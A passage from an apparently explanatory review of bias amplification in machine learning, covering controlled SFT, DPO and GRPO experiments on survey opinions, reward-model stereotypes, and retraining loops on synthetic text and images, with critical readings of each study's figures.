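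Fresh human data limit the effect here too. Ferbach and colleagues show that when each round mixes real data with curated output, the average reward still rises above its starting level, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution. In the doctor example, with half real data and very many pictures per prompt, the men's share settles at about 80% instead of approaching 100%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same tendencies in an experiment on ten classes of small images. Under ordinary curation, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward. When an attacker manipulated the selection, real data moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a small amount was not enough.

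The proofs for training without real data assume that the model can learn any distribution exactly and that all users share one fixed reward. The shared reward is the less plausible assumption, and relaxing it can reverse the outcome. If half the users prefer pictures of men by 70 to 30, the other half prefer pictures of women by the same margin, and users again choose from very many pictures, the share of pictures showing men drops from 70% to 67% in the first round and keeps falling towards 50%.

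## Controlled experiments on post-training

To find out what SFT, DPO and GRPO do in practice, a researcher has to know the exact mix of the training data and vary it while holding everything else fixed. Liu and colleagues did this with political and social opinions.

### Training on a known mix of opinions

Their questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked American adults between 2017 and 2021. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high-school education, and Evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They treated each group's most common answer as its opinion and kept only questions on which the two groups' opinions fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion.

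The researchers used half of the questions for training, each in 25 reworded versions, so the party corpus has 2,500 examples. They held out the other half to test whether a lean spreads to questions not covered in training. They then made eleven versions of each corpus, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

Each training method uses the mix differently. In SFT, the model imitates whichever group's answer the example contains. In DPO, every example pairs the two groups' answers, and the mix determines how often each group's answer counts as the better one. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a question. The scorer then draws one group's answer at random, in the corpus proportions, and rewards each of the model's answers that gives the same option.

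The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT has to come first because it teaches the model to reply with an option number. Before this training, all three models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. Every stage except the last used a 50:50 corpus, so the last stage usually started from a model that leaned little either way.

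The agreement score is

agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

and the amplification score is the agreement score minus group 1's share of the corpus. (When group 1 is the minority, the subtraction runs the other way, so a positive score always means that the majority gained.) Suppose a corpus is 70% Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 88 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 10, and some other answer to 2. Agreement is 88/98, or about 90%, and amplification is 20 points. In one of the real runs, Llama reached 72% agreement with Democrats after SFT on a corpus that was 60% Democratic, which is an amplification of 12 points.

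### Amplification on the five paths

For questions covered in training, the average amplification was positive on every path. The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of model and attribute that Liu and colleagues report in their appendices.

| Training path | Covered questions, average | Covered questions, range | Other questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
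| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

Each figure covers the eight lopsided mixes between 10% and 90%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would average 25 points on them, so SFT followed by DPO produced about two-thirds of the maximum amplification. Only one of the 45 results for covered questions was negative (Qwen3 on education, with DPO last). The two paths ending in GRPO amplified least, although results for SFT followed by GRPO varied widely by model. Qwen3 scored 1 to 3 points, while Llama and OLMo scored 8 to 15.

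On the other questions, the models still moved towards the majority in their corpus, mostly as its share went from 30% to 70%, and then levelled off. The shift was smaller than the change in the corpus, so 43 of the 45 scores are negative, which counts as dampening under the definitions used here. Even so, training on one set of opinions changed the models' answers to questions they had not been trained on.

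In a second set of runs, having the model write out a chain of thought before choosing an option removed most of the amplification. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of reasoning in support of each training answer. The models still learned the corpus's lean, but agreement stayed close to the corpus share and fell below it on the two paths ending in DPO.

### What the score picks up

The amplification score counts only the option with the highest probability, which turns a majority into a certainty, as with the blurred photographs. A model that copied a 70:30 mix perfectly on every question would therefore score 30 points of amplification. The 15 points after SFT could arise even if the model learned the probabilities without distortion.

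Liu and colleagues checked this with a score based on all the probabilities. Amplification stayed positive but fell on every path, most of all for SFT. This check also has a weakness, because it places the model on a line between the two groups' actual survey answers, which are often close together. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose "agree". A model that faithfully copies a 60:40 corpus gives "agree" a probability of 60%, matching Democrats, so it gets an agreement score of 100% and an amplification of 40 points.

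The study's confidence index, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, provides better evidence. It runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option is certain. With a 50:50 corpus, the index was below 0.25 after SFT, as it should be for evenly split data. It was about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. DPO, at least, seems to have produced confident answers despite the evenly split training data.

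The path with the least amplification was thus also the most confident. With a balanced corpus, its models put nearly all their probability on one answer per question. They favored the Democratic answer on some questions and the Republican answer on others, so the total came out about even. The amplification score can therefore be low even when a model has collapsed to one answer per question, and a user who asked about a single issue would get the same side almost every time.

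Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's scores may also be low because it barely changed the model. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the eight sampled answers. If all eight pick the same option, they earn nearly the same reward and the model hardly changes. After DPO has made the answers consistent, GRPO has little to learn from, so the model stays close to where the earlier stages left it. Those stages were balanced in this experiment, but if they were skewed in a product, GRPO would preserve the skew for the same reason.

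DPO fell short of its theoretical optimum. The experiment used β = 0.1, and at that value the formula for two answers gives the majority answer a probability of 98% for a balanced model trained on 60:40 comparisons. The majority answer should therefore be the top answer on almost every question, but Llama's agreement in that case was only 75%. Either training stopped early or the mix varied around 60:40 from question to question.

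The most serious problem is that, to a large extent, the models learned which number to give for each question. When the researchers reversed the order of the options but still numbered them from 1, the effect of the corpus usually reversed too, so that more Democratic training data produced more Republican answers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, only a little after SFT alone but a great deal on the longer paths. The models still amplified a majority pattern, but Liu and colleagues' term for this, "value preference", seems too strong.

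### Undoing a lean

Balanced data can restore an even split in a model that is already one-sided, but only with some training methods. Liu and colleagues took eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each one further on every mix. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even split with a corpus between 40% and 60% Democratic. The result was the same for the other two model families.

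DPO on a balanced corpus left the models close to where they had started. When Llama started out entirely Republican, DPO needed a corpus that was about 70% Democratic to bring it near an even split. GRPO failed altogether from that start, even with a 100% Democratic corpus, probably because a model that always gives the Republican answer never produces a Democratic one for the scorer to reward. Similarly, a base model that writes "he" 99% of the time barely responds to raters who prefer "she".

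Paths with both DPO and GRPO left more models that no final-stage mix could bring back to even. When GRPO came last, this happened with 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 Qwen3 models and 8 OLMo models. When DPO came last, it happened with 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen3 models and no OLMo models. In these runs, every stage before the last used the original lopsided mix, which is probably closer to real development than the balanced stages of the main experiment.

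Some corrections were also easy to undo. The researchers took Llama models that had started out Republican and become Democratic after one more training stage, then halved the weight changes from that last stage. On average, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back to Republican, while no answers flipped in models that had been Republican throughout. A developer who looked only at the agreement score after retraining would not notice this.

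### Transfer to student models

Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers that leaned in opposite directions and had each answer 5,000 questions from WinoGrande (working out what a sentence refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). None of the questions asked for an opinion. The researchers then trained three smaller models on the answers.

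The students still leaned slightly towards their teachers' side. On the covered opinion questions, the paired teachers differed in agreement by 62.8 points on average. Their students differed by 3.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.6 for OLMo 2 1B. The gap was positive for every teacher path, attribute, student and question source when the researchers averaged over the other factors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

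Option numbers may explain part of the transfer. WinoGrande has numbered options, and the teachers' share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95%, although "1" was correct 51% of the time. A student could have learned that preference and applied it to the opinion questions. This doesn't explain the transfer through GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out full solutions. The students inherited only 2% to 9% of the gap. Such a large reduction in one step gives little support to the idea that bias compounds through distillation on unrelated tasks.

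### What bias benchmarks missed

Liu and colleagues also ran three standard tests of social bias on the trained models. BBQ consists of questions about pairs of people, and the accompanying text doesn't always give enough information to answer them. CrowS-Pairs measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a counterpart about another group. Scores on both stayed fairly stable as the corpus shifted from one group's opinions to the other's. Scores on DiscrimEval, which tests yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, genders and races, did change, especially when one party supplied nearly all the opinions, but in no consistent direction.

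A developer who relied on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs would therefore have seen little difference between a model that sided with Democrats on almost every covered question and one that sided with Republicans. These benchmarks test for stereotypes rather than views on policy, so this isn't a fault in them. But it does make the amplification results limited evidence about stereotypes, because a model may become much more one-sided in its opinions with no matching change in how it treats women or minorities.

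### Bias in reward models

The researchers chose how biased the reward was in these experiments, whereas in RLHF the bias comes from a reward model, and the model's developer may not know what that bias is.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every answer option for Pew survey questions, then converted the scores into percentages. The results were closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. The ranking of the 60 demographic groups by closeness was also fairly similar across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Describing a group in the prompt barely helped, and in most cases the models matched the group's opinions better without the description.

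The models may be similar because they learned the same preferences from overlapping data. The similarity could also come partly from converting scores into percentages. Reward scores have no natural scale, so a model whose scores lie close together will produce nearly even percentages on every question and so resemble whichever group is most divided. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the study shows bias in old reward models. It can't show amplification, because Elle didn't compare the models with the human ratings used to train them.

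Newer reward models can favour stereotypes in some categories and anti-stereotypes in others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five leading reward models on StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. All five favoured the stereotype for gender, and four did for profession. All five favoured the anti-stereotype for religion, and four did for race, where the fifth was almost exactly neutral.

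Skywork 8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, preferred the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but this average hides differences between categories. The model preferred the stereotype in 64% of the gender pairs and 58% of the profession pairs, but in only 43% of the race pairs and 40% of the religion pairs. These percentages are converted from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

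The pattern for gender and profession holds more widely. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype, 12 preferred the occupational one, and none significantly preferred the reverse. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven avoided it. The seven that avoided it ranked highest on RewardBench, the usual quality test for reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data work against racial and religious stereotypes but not against gender and occupational ones. That would fit the argument about typical data fairly well, since conformity would survive wherever raters and developers had not pushed against it.

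However, the results depend a good deal on the test. On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, the reward models did not all lean the same way. Skywork preferred the male version in 73% of pairs, while Eurus 7B preferred the female version in 65%. ArmoRM 8B was almost perfectly neutral on WinoGender but had the strongest gender stereotypes of the five on StereoSet. Wording also matters. An explicit instruction to complete the sentence cut Skywork's preference for the male version to 61%.

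Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a model to favor irrelevant text. InternLM2 7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five models, ranked an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When explicitly instructed to continue the text, it mostly preferred the coherent sentence, but it also no longer preferred anti-stereotypes overall.

A preference for gender stereotypes in reward models is compatible with Gadhia and colleagues' finding that each stage of post-training put more women into OLMo 3's stories. A reward model can favour stories with a woman as the main character and also favour stereotypical descriptions of her. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train a language model with any of these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the preference would carry over to a finished assistant.

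The evidence on style allows a closer comparison between models and people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used pairs of answers to the same question that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models and three commercial language models.

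The reward models preferred the formatted answer 89.5% of the time. In a sample of their training data, annotators had chosen the formatted answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was formatted. The two figures come from different pairs of answers, so the 24-point difference is not a reliable measure of amplification. People who judged the test pairs also tended to like lists, and the reward models contradicted the human majority in only about 15% of those cases.

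Vagueness and jargon are clearer cases, since the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people judging the same pairs. The reward model therefore rewarded features that those people mildly disliked. It may well have amplified a slight preference in its training data, though, where annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. A language model tuned on such rewards could become wordier and vaguer than its raters wanted, even if none of them liked vagueness.

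### Too uniform or too varied

The case against a general law of amplification rests largely on *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which measures the chance that two answers to the same prompt agree, then divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For example, if human answers split 70:30, the chance of agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. If the model's answers split 84.5:15.5, the chance is about 0.74, which gives a ratio of about 1.27.

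Training on a limited sample can raise or lower the ratio. Random error raises it on average. For example, if one training run learns 60% and another learns 80%, their mean is the correct 70%, but the chance that two samples from the same model agree averages 0.60 instead of 0.58. Starting with probabilities spread too evenly lowers the ratio until the model has learned enough. The researchers trained thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities and found both outcomes.

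They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for an answer as a member of that group. Before fine-tuning, three models gave answers that were too uniform on every survey, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, started with a ratio close to 1, but small amounts of training made its answers too uniform as well, with a ratio of up to 2.22 on the General Social Survey. After more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys.

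Fine-tuning on human solutions had a similar effect on code, moving four models closer to the human level of variety. Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied than human solutions to the same problems, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

A model can have a ratio of 1 even if it reverses the proportions of the human answers, because a 30:70 split has the same chance of agreement as a 70:30 split. The researchers therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between options to match the human answers. The typical amount fell from 32–76% to 6–11%, so the models had come closer to what people said.

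This result seems to conflict with the 15 points of amplification that Liu and colleagues found after SFT, also on survey opinions and with a similar amount of data. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, since one study used the model's probabilities and the other counted its top answers. If so, a model can learn a divided opinion quite accurately from SFT with enough data, and its answers become one-sided when a program always picks the most likely option. The result doesn't extend to DPO or RLHF, which optimize for something other than copying human answers.

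### From small models to commercial assistants

Liu and colleagues' training runs were much simpler than those behind a commercial assistant. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, their corpora contain a few thousand examples, all about opinions, and every answer is an option number. Users of a commercial assistant mostly ask open questions and get paragraphs back, often after the model has reasoned. Amplification largely vanished when models reasoned before answering.

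The researchers' extra checks rule out some simple explanations. Amplification persisted with three random seeds and when training started from instruction-tuned models. It was stronger when the researchers updated all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model than when they trained only a small set of added weights, as in the main runs. Mixing in up to five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question reduced amplification only slightly, though opinion questions probably make up a far smaller share of a commercial training mix.

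Results that follow from how a training method works are the most likely to carry over to large systems. Whatever the model's size, GRPO can't reward an answer that the model never gives, and DPO starts from the probabilities set by earlier training stages. A developer who wants to correct a lean should therefore expect balanced demonstrations to do more than balanced comparisons, and should try them before the model's answers have become firm. The specific figures are less likely to carry over. Outsiders usually can't calculate the same score for a commercial assistant, because developers rarely publish the mix of opinions in their post-training data.

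## Experiments that retrain models on model output

Distillation is a single step, and the student models kept little of their teachers' bias. To find out whether bias compounds, researchers have to repeat the step on the same subject, training each new model on text or images generated by the previous one.

### Loop designs

The designs differ in what happens to the old data. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, so no human data remain after the first round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warn that later models then learn a distorted picture of reality. Under accumulation, each round adds synthetic data to all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models trained this way did not collapse. However, *Recursive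 Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a large amount of synthetic data still leaves the final model worse than one trained on human data alone. Other designs keep the human data plus only the newest synthetic batch, or add real data in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding real data as a remedy alongside accumulation.

In the doctor example, with a sharpening power of 1.2, ten rounds of replacement raise the share of "he" from 70% to 99.5%. If every earlier batch stays in the training set and all batches are the same size, the tenth model writes "he" only 81% of the time. Accumulation slows the amplification but does not limit how far it can go, because the human share of the data keeps shrinking, falling to a tenth by the tenth model.

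Researchers also choose where each round of training starts. They can start every round from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, so that only the data carry over from one round to the next. Or they can continue training the previous round's model, whose weights still carry the effects of datasets since discarded. The second option trains the model more in total, so a fair comparison needs a control model trained for as many rounds on human text.

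### Biographies from a small language model

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran both versions and included such a control. They used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 English biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection labelled by profession and gender. They took equal numbers of biographies from each of 28 professions but didn't balance gender within each one. In the test biographies, about 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men.

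The model was first trained on the human biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In the "seeded" runs, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so on average only about half of the resulting text was synthetic. In the "few-shot" runs, it was given three human biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. The "recursive" runs continued training the last model, while the "iterative" runs restarted from a fixed checkpoint. The paper is inconsistent about whether that checkpoint was the original base model or the one trained on human biographies. The sampling temperature was 0.9, which by itself makes likely words slightly more likely.

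The main measure is the equal opportunity gap. The model reads a human-written biography held back from training and chooses between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as physician when the correct answer is nurse. The gap for a profession is the share of men's biographies that the model gets right minus the share of women's. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female surgeons, the gap is 10 percentage points. To combine the gaps for the 28 professions, Proskurina and colleagues square them, average the squares and take the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight and ignores whether they favour men or women.

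The combined gap rose from 10.32 points in the base model to 13.18 after the round of training on human text, when the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was 42.14%. The table shows the later results, with MMLU scores in the last column.

| Later training | Gap one round later | Highest later gap | Final gap | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same human text, four more rounds | 12.57 | 12.57 | 12.57 | 34.57% |
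| Seeded, recursive | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.08% |
| Few-shot, recursive | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.63% |
| Seeded, iterative | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.14% |
| Few-shot, iterative | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.31% |

The best evidence in the study is the control, in which repeated training on human biographies never pushed the gap above its starting point of 13.18. All four synthetic runs widened the gap immediately. Something about the model's own text, and not just extra training, made the model treat men's and women's biographies less equally.

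The changes behind the combined figure are very uneven. In the seeded recursive run, two professions account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. The gap for attorneys, with paralegal as the alternative, grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in men's favour, and the gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in women's favour. Both changes fit the stereotype. Of the 28 professions' gaps, 20 were wider at the end than after the human round, but six of those 20 had changed direction, including the one for software engineers. The figures are also noisy. The gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 over the last three rounds, and the tables have no error bars.

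There is less evidence that the bias compounds. In the seeded iterative run, the gap rose by 4.3 points in the first round, then showed no clear trend and was 0.4 points higher four rounds later. The gap rose further in the seeded recursive run, but most of the increase came in the fourth round, when it went from 15.90 to 20.37. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the effect. That holds for the seeded runs, but the highest few-shot gap occurred with restarts.

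### Whether bias rises before quality falls

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse" and argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If so, a developer who watched only standard quality measures would notice the bias too late.

The first round of the seeded recursive run supports them, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU fell by only 0.2. By the third round, however, MMLU had fallen by 6.6 points and the gap had hardly changed since the first round. The gap's largest increase came later. Whether the gap grows before MMLU falls therefore depends on whether one looks at the gap's first increase or its largest.

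MMLU scores are also an unreliable sign of collapse in this experiment. In the control, which used no synthetic text, the score fell from 44.38% in the base model to 34.57% after five rounds. In the seeded run, it was 33.82% after one human round and four seeded rounds. Most of the loss in the seeded run therefore probably comes from training a small model only on biographies, which makes it lose other knowledge.

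In the few-shot recursive run, the model deteriorated much faster than the control, and its MMLU score ended at about 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. The bias measure, the gap between men and women, peaked in the second round and was nearly back at its starting value by the fifth. For attorneys, it fell from 43.8 points to 0.2. A model that has partly lost the ability to tell professions apart can treat men and women more alike. An auditor who tested only the final model would have found almost no amplification.

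Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on each round's own training data. It fell from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded recursive run, which may only mean that the model's biographies were more predictable than human ones. The control's perplexity also fell, to 12.01, as the model saw the same biographies repeatedly. Neither result shows that the model got better at predicting new human text.

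The other bias measures give conflicting results. On CrowS-Pairs, the model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 57.8% of gender pairs after the human round, 61.3% one seeded recursive round later, and 55.6% at the end. SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gender it mentions, rose in every round of the same run, from 0.509 to 1.020. There is no human-only figure for SoFA, so this apparent compounding can't be separated from the effect of repeated training. On a third measure, the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies, the human-only control moved from −0.093 to −0.103, almost as far as the synthetic runs, which reached −0.106. The growth in that measure therefore seems to come mainly from repeated training.

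### Political slant in GPT-2's news articles

The GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a clearer rise in bias over several rounds. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the balanced set of news articles, used it to generate a synthetic set of the same size, and trained the next model on that set, repeating the process for ten generations. The right-leaning share of the output grew from 53.7% to 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones.

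GPT-2 generated each article by continuing the title and successive 64-token pieces of the original, with no randomness in its choice of tokens. This method probably contributed to the amplification. Taori and Hashimoto's beam-search runs showed that a loop can amplify bias much faster without ordinary sampling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation only on sampled text and left the harder case of text generated without sampling to later work.

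It is also somewhat unclear what the classifier measured in later generations, so the early rise in slant is easier to trust than the later plateau. The classifier performed well on human articles, but by the tenth generation much of the output was barely language. One article, originally about immigration policy, had turned into long repetitions of "the president", and the classifier gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The text quality index, which runs from 0 for noise to 3 for clean sentences, fell over the generations, while perplexity improved because repetitive text is easy to predict.

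Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was deliberate overfitting, with 25 passes over the data instead of 5. It was based on Taori and Hashimoto's theory that a model that memorises its training data should reproduce the proportions in them. Overfitting reduced the slant in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text worse. The second remedy, preservation, put a random 10% of the human articles back into training each round. The third was accumulation. Preservation and accumulation both kept the text from collapsing and brought the right-leaning share in generation 10 down to 41.9% and 42.7% respectively, lower than GPT-2's 46.8% before any fine-tuning.

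A second experiment with preservation began with only centrist human articles. The text stayed readable, and the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% in the first model to 88.2% in the tenth generation. Since the human articles were 100% centrist, the output was moving towards its training data, and each round of preservation added more centrist articles. Wang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that bias can grow without model collapse, which is true if bias is measured against the first model's output. In both experiments, preservation pulled the output towards the mix of the human articles, which was balanced in the first experiment.

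To find out whether slant and collapse have the same cause, the researchers also examined the neurons (small computing units) in 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. For each of 9,216 neurons, they tested whether changes in its weight correlated with changes in slant or text quality. They found 3,243 neurons correlated with slant and 1,033 with quality, with 389 in both groups, and concluded that largely separate groups of neurons drive the two effects.

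The overlap is small, but it is about what one would expect if the two effects were unrelated, since two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about 364 neurons by chance. This fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion but does not show that any neuron causes either effect. The 5% significance threshold was also loose. About 460 of the 9,216 neurons should pass it by chance, nearly half the number on the quality list. When Wang and colleagues used the neurons' activity instead of their weights, only 2 neurons passed for quality. They took this as strong evidence for separate pathways, but 2 is so far below 460 that it might instead indicate a problem with the test.

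Their simulation is more informative about the mechanism. They fitted a simple curve to 100,000 samples, drew new samples from the curve, and repeated this ten times, so chance had almost no effect. With ordinary fitting, the curve did not move. When they weighted each sample by its probability under the previous model, the curve moved towards the original model's bias and became narrower. This weighting effectively squares the model's probabilities, so it is the same sharpening as in the doctor example, with a power of 2. The simulation confirms that a constant push compounds even without sampling error, but it can't show that fine-tuning GPT-2 involves such a push.

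### Chains of classifiers and image generators

Bias can also build up when each classifier learns from labels that the previous one assigned. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested such chains on two sets of digits, coloured to create a majority and a minority group, and two sets of photographs of faces. All the images came from one generator.

On the coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder of the two digit sets, two measures of unequal treatment each rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One compares how often each group gets the favourable label, and the other compares the groups' error rates. On FairFace, a collection of face images balanced by race and gender, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 57% to chance level within ten generations.

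Each classifier looked nearly 100% accurate and completely fair when judged against its predecessor's labels, because it had copied the predecessor's errors. A developer who uses the previous model as the baseline can therefore measure no amplification in any round, even as the bias grows across the chain.

In a second set of chains, each image generator also trained on its predecessor's pictures. The results were more extreme and harder to predict. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority gender group disappeared from the output, but the pictures also drifted towards the "not attractive" label, even though most of the original photographs were labelled "attractive". One set of digits turned into shapes like an 8, which changed the balance of labels but not of colours. The FairFace pictures deteriorated badly, but the balance between groups held. Collapse seems to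 favour whatever is easy for the generator to produce, which is often, but not always, the majority case.

To correct the bias, Wyllie and colleagues changed how they assembled each training batch. Their method, STAR, draws about a quarter more samples than the batch needs (a third more for the harder digits). It then tries to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label, and adds samples at random if some quotas stay short. In the chains of classifiers, this made treatment more equal on both digit sets and on CelebA. On the easier digits, the gap in error rates began to widen again after generation 15, even though favourable labels became more evenly spread. When the original labels are unbalanced, filling equal quotas is a different goal from equalising error rates.

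Applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than applying it to the classifiers did. STAR was much less successful on FairFace, because the first generator rarely produced convincing faces from the smaller groups, which left too few images for resampling to fill those groups' quotas.

### Synthetic pictures in later training sets

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested what happens when synthetic images spread through a dataset. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photographs in two datasets with images that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the original captions, then trained new models on the results. The larger dataset had 2.8 million images. They ran only one round of replacement and training, so the experiment tests whether synthetic images add bias but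 not whether the bias compounds over repeated rounds.

As the synthetic share of the training data grew, the model's success at finding the picture that matched a caption differed more between age groups, less between men and women, and by the same amount between people with lighter and darker skin. Half of the results for this type of model had no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues tested captioning models by masking any words in the captions that state a person's skin tone, then measuring how easily a classifier could still guess it. They subtracted the same score for human captions. For one model, the difference rose from 1.1 with real photographs to 3.1 with synthetic ones. For the other, it was 2.2 in both cases. Gender scores rose and fell without a pattern.

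Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias wasn't amplified more. The original photographs may already have been as skewed as the generator. In one test set, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about nine to one, so adding synthetic pictures with a similar skew would change little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in group scenes, which may have kept later models from learning gender or age from them. If blurring is the reason, the gender gap narrowed because the pictures were poor, and it might not narrow with better generators.

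Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a retraining loop closer to what a careful developer might do. They kept all the original images, added synthetic ones from at most the last three generators, and filtered out poor images. "Bias" in their study mostly means unequal accuracy between subgroups, such as digits of different colours or kinds of animal within a broader class, so the results are only indirect evidence about social bias.

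With coloured digits, the standard fairness scores held steady or improved slightly over ten generations, even when the researchers had distributed the colours unevenly at the start. Results for the weakest subgroups varied by model. With CIFAR, a set of small photographs, models trained from scratch became fairer on two of three measures, but one model lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Models pretrained on another image collection more often became both less accurate and less fair. On Hard ImageNet, where backgrounds reveal the correct label, the classifiers came to rely less on the background, although the larger ones also became less accurate.

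To explain these varied results, Zhang, Liang and colleagues propose that each round multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the model and the quality of the pictures. They didn't estimate this factor, which can be above or below one, so their formula allows bias to grow, shrink or stay the same. Their results count against the idea that retraining on model output must amplify bias, at least while the human data stay in the training set. They are weaker evidence that synthetic data improve fairness, because some of the gaps narrowed while the models were getting worse.

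### How much human data it takes

A small amount of human data can be enough to prevent model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original articles kept GPT-2's text readable. In the captioning test, quality fell only slightly until 80% of the photographs were synthetic, then dropped sharply when the last real ones were replaced. The skin-tone score worsened earlier, rising from 1.1 to 1.9 when only a fifth of the photographs were synthetic, although it fluctuated after that.

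Preventing bias amplification may require a much larger share of human text, as Taori and Hashimoto's bound implies. In the doctor example, "he" stays at about 78% when half the training text is human, but climbs to about 96% when only a tenth is. The biographies suggest that even half may not prevent amplification, since the gap still widened in the seeded runs, where nearly half of the text was human. However, the human text always came first in each biography, so the model learned how biographies continue largely from its own writing.

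The composition of the human data matters as much as its quantity. The balanced news articles reduced GPT-2's slant, while the centrist ones increased it. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the retained articles by category to offset a known bias, but warn that a selected sample loses some of the original variety and could bring back model collapse.

Human data can also change in response to the models. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by assuming that people stop contributing data when a classifier treats them badly. They trained each model on half synthetic and half human data, but sampled the human half in proportion to the previous classifier's decisions. The human data still slowed the decline considerably, but the minority group's share of that data could shrink from round to round. In this setting, correcting the classifiers' training batches worked better than correcting the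 generators' batches, because fairer classifiers also kept the human half balanced.

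## Experiments that add or remove counter-examples

If models amplify bias because their training text contains too few exceptions, deleting exceptions should increase the bias and adding them should reduce it. Developers run a rough, unintended version of the deletion experiment whenever they filter web text to remove abuse, pornography and junk.

### How filters choose text

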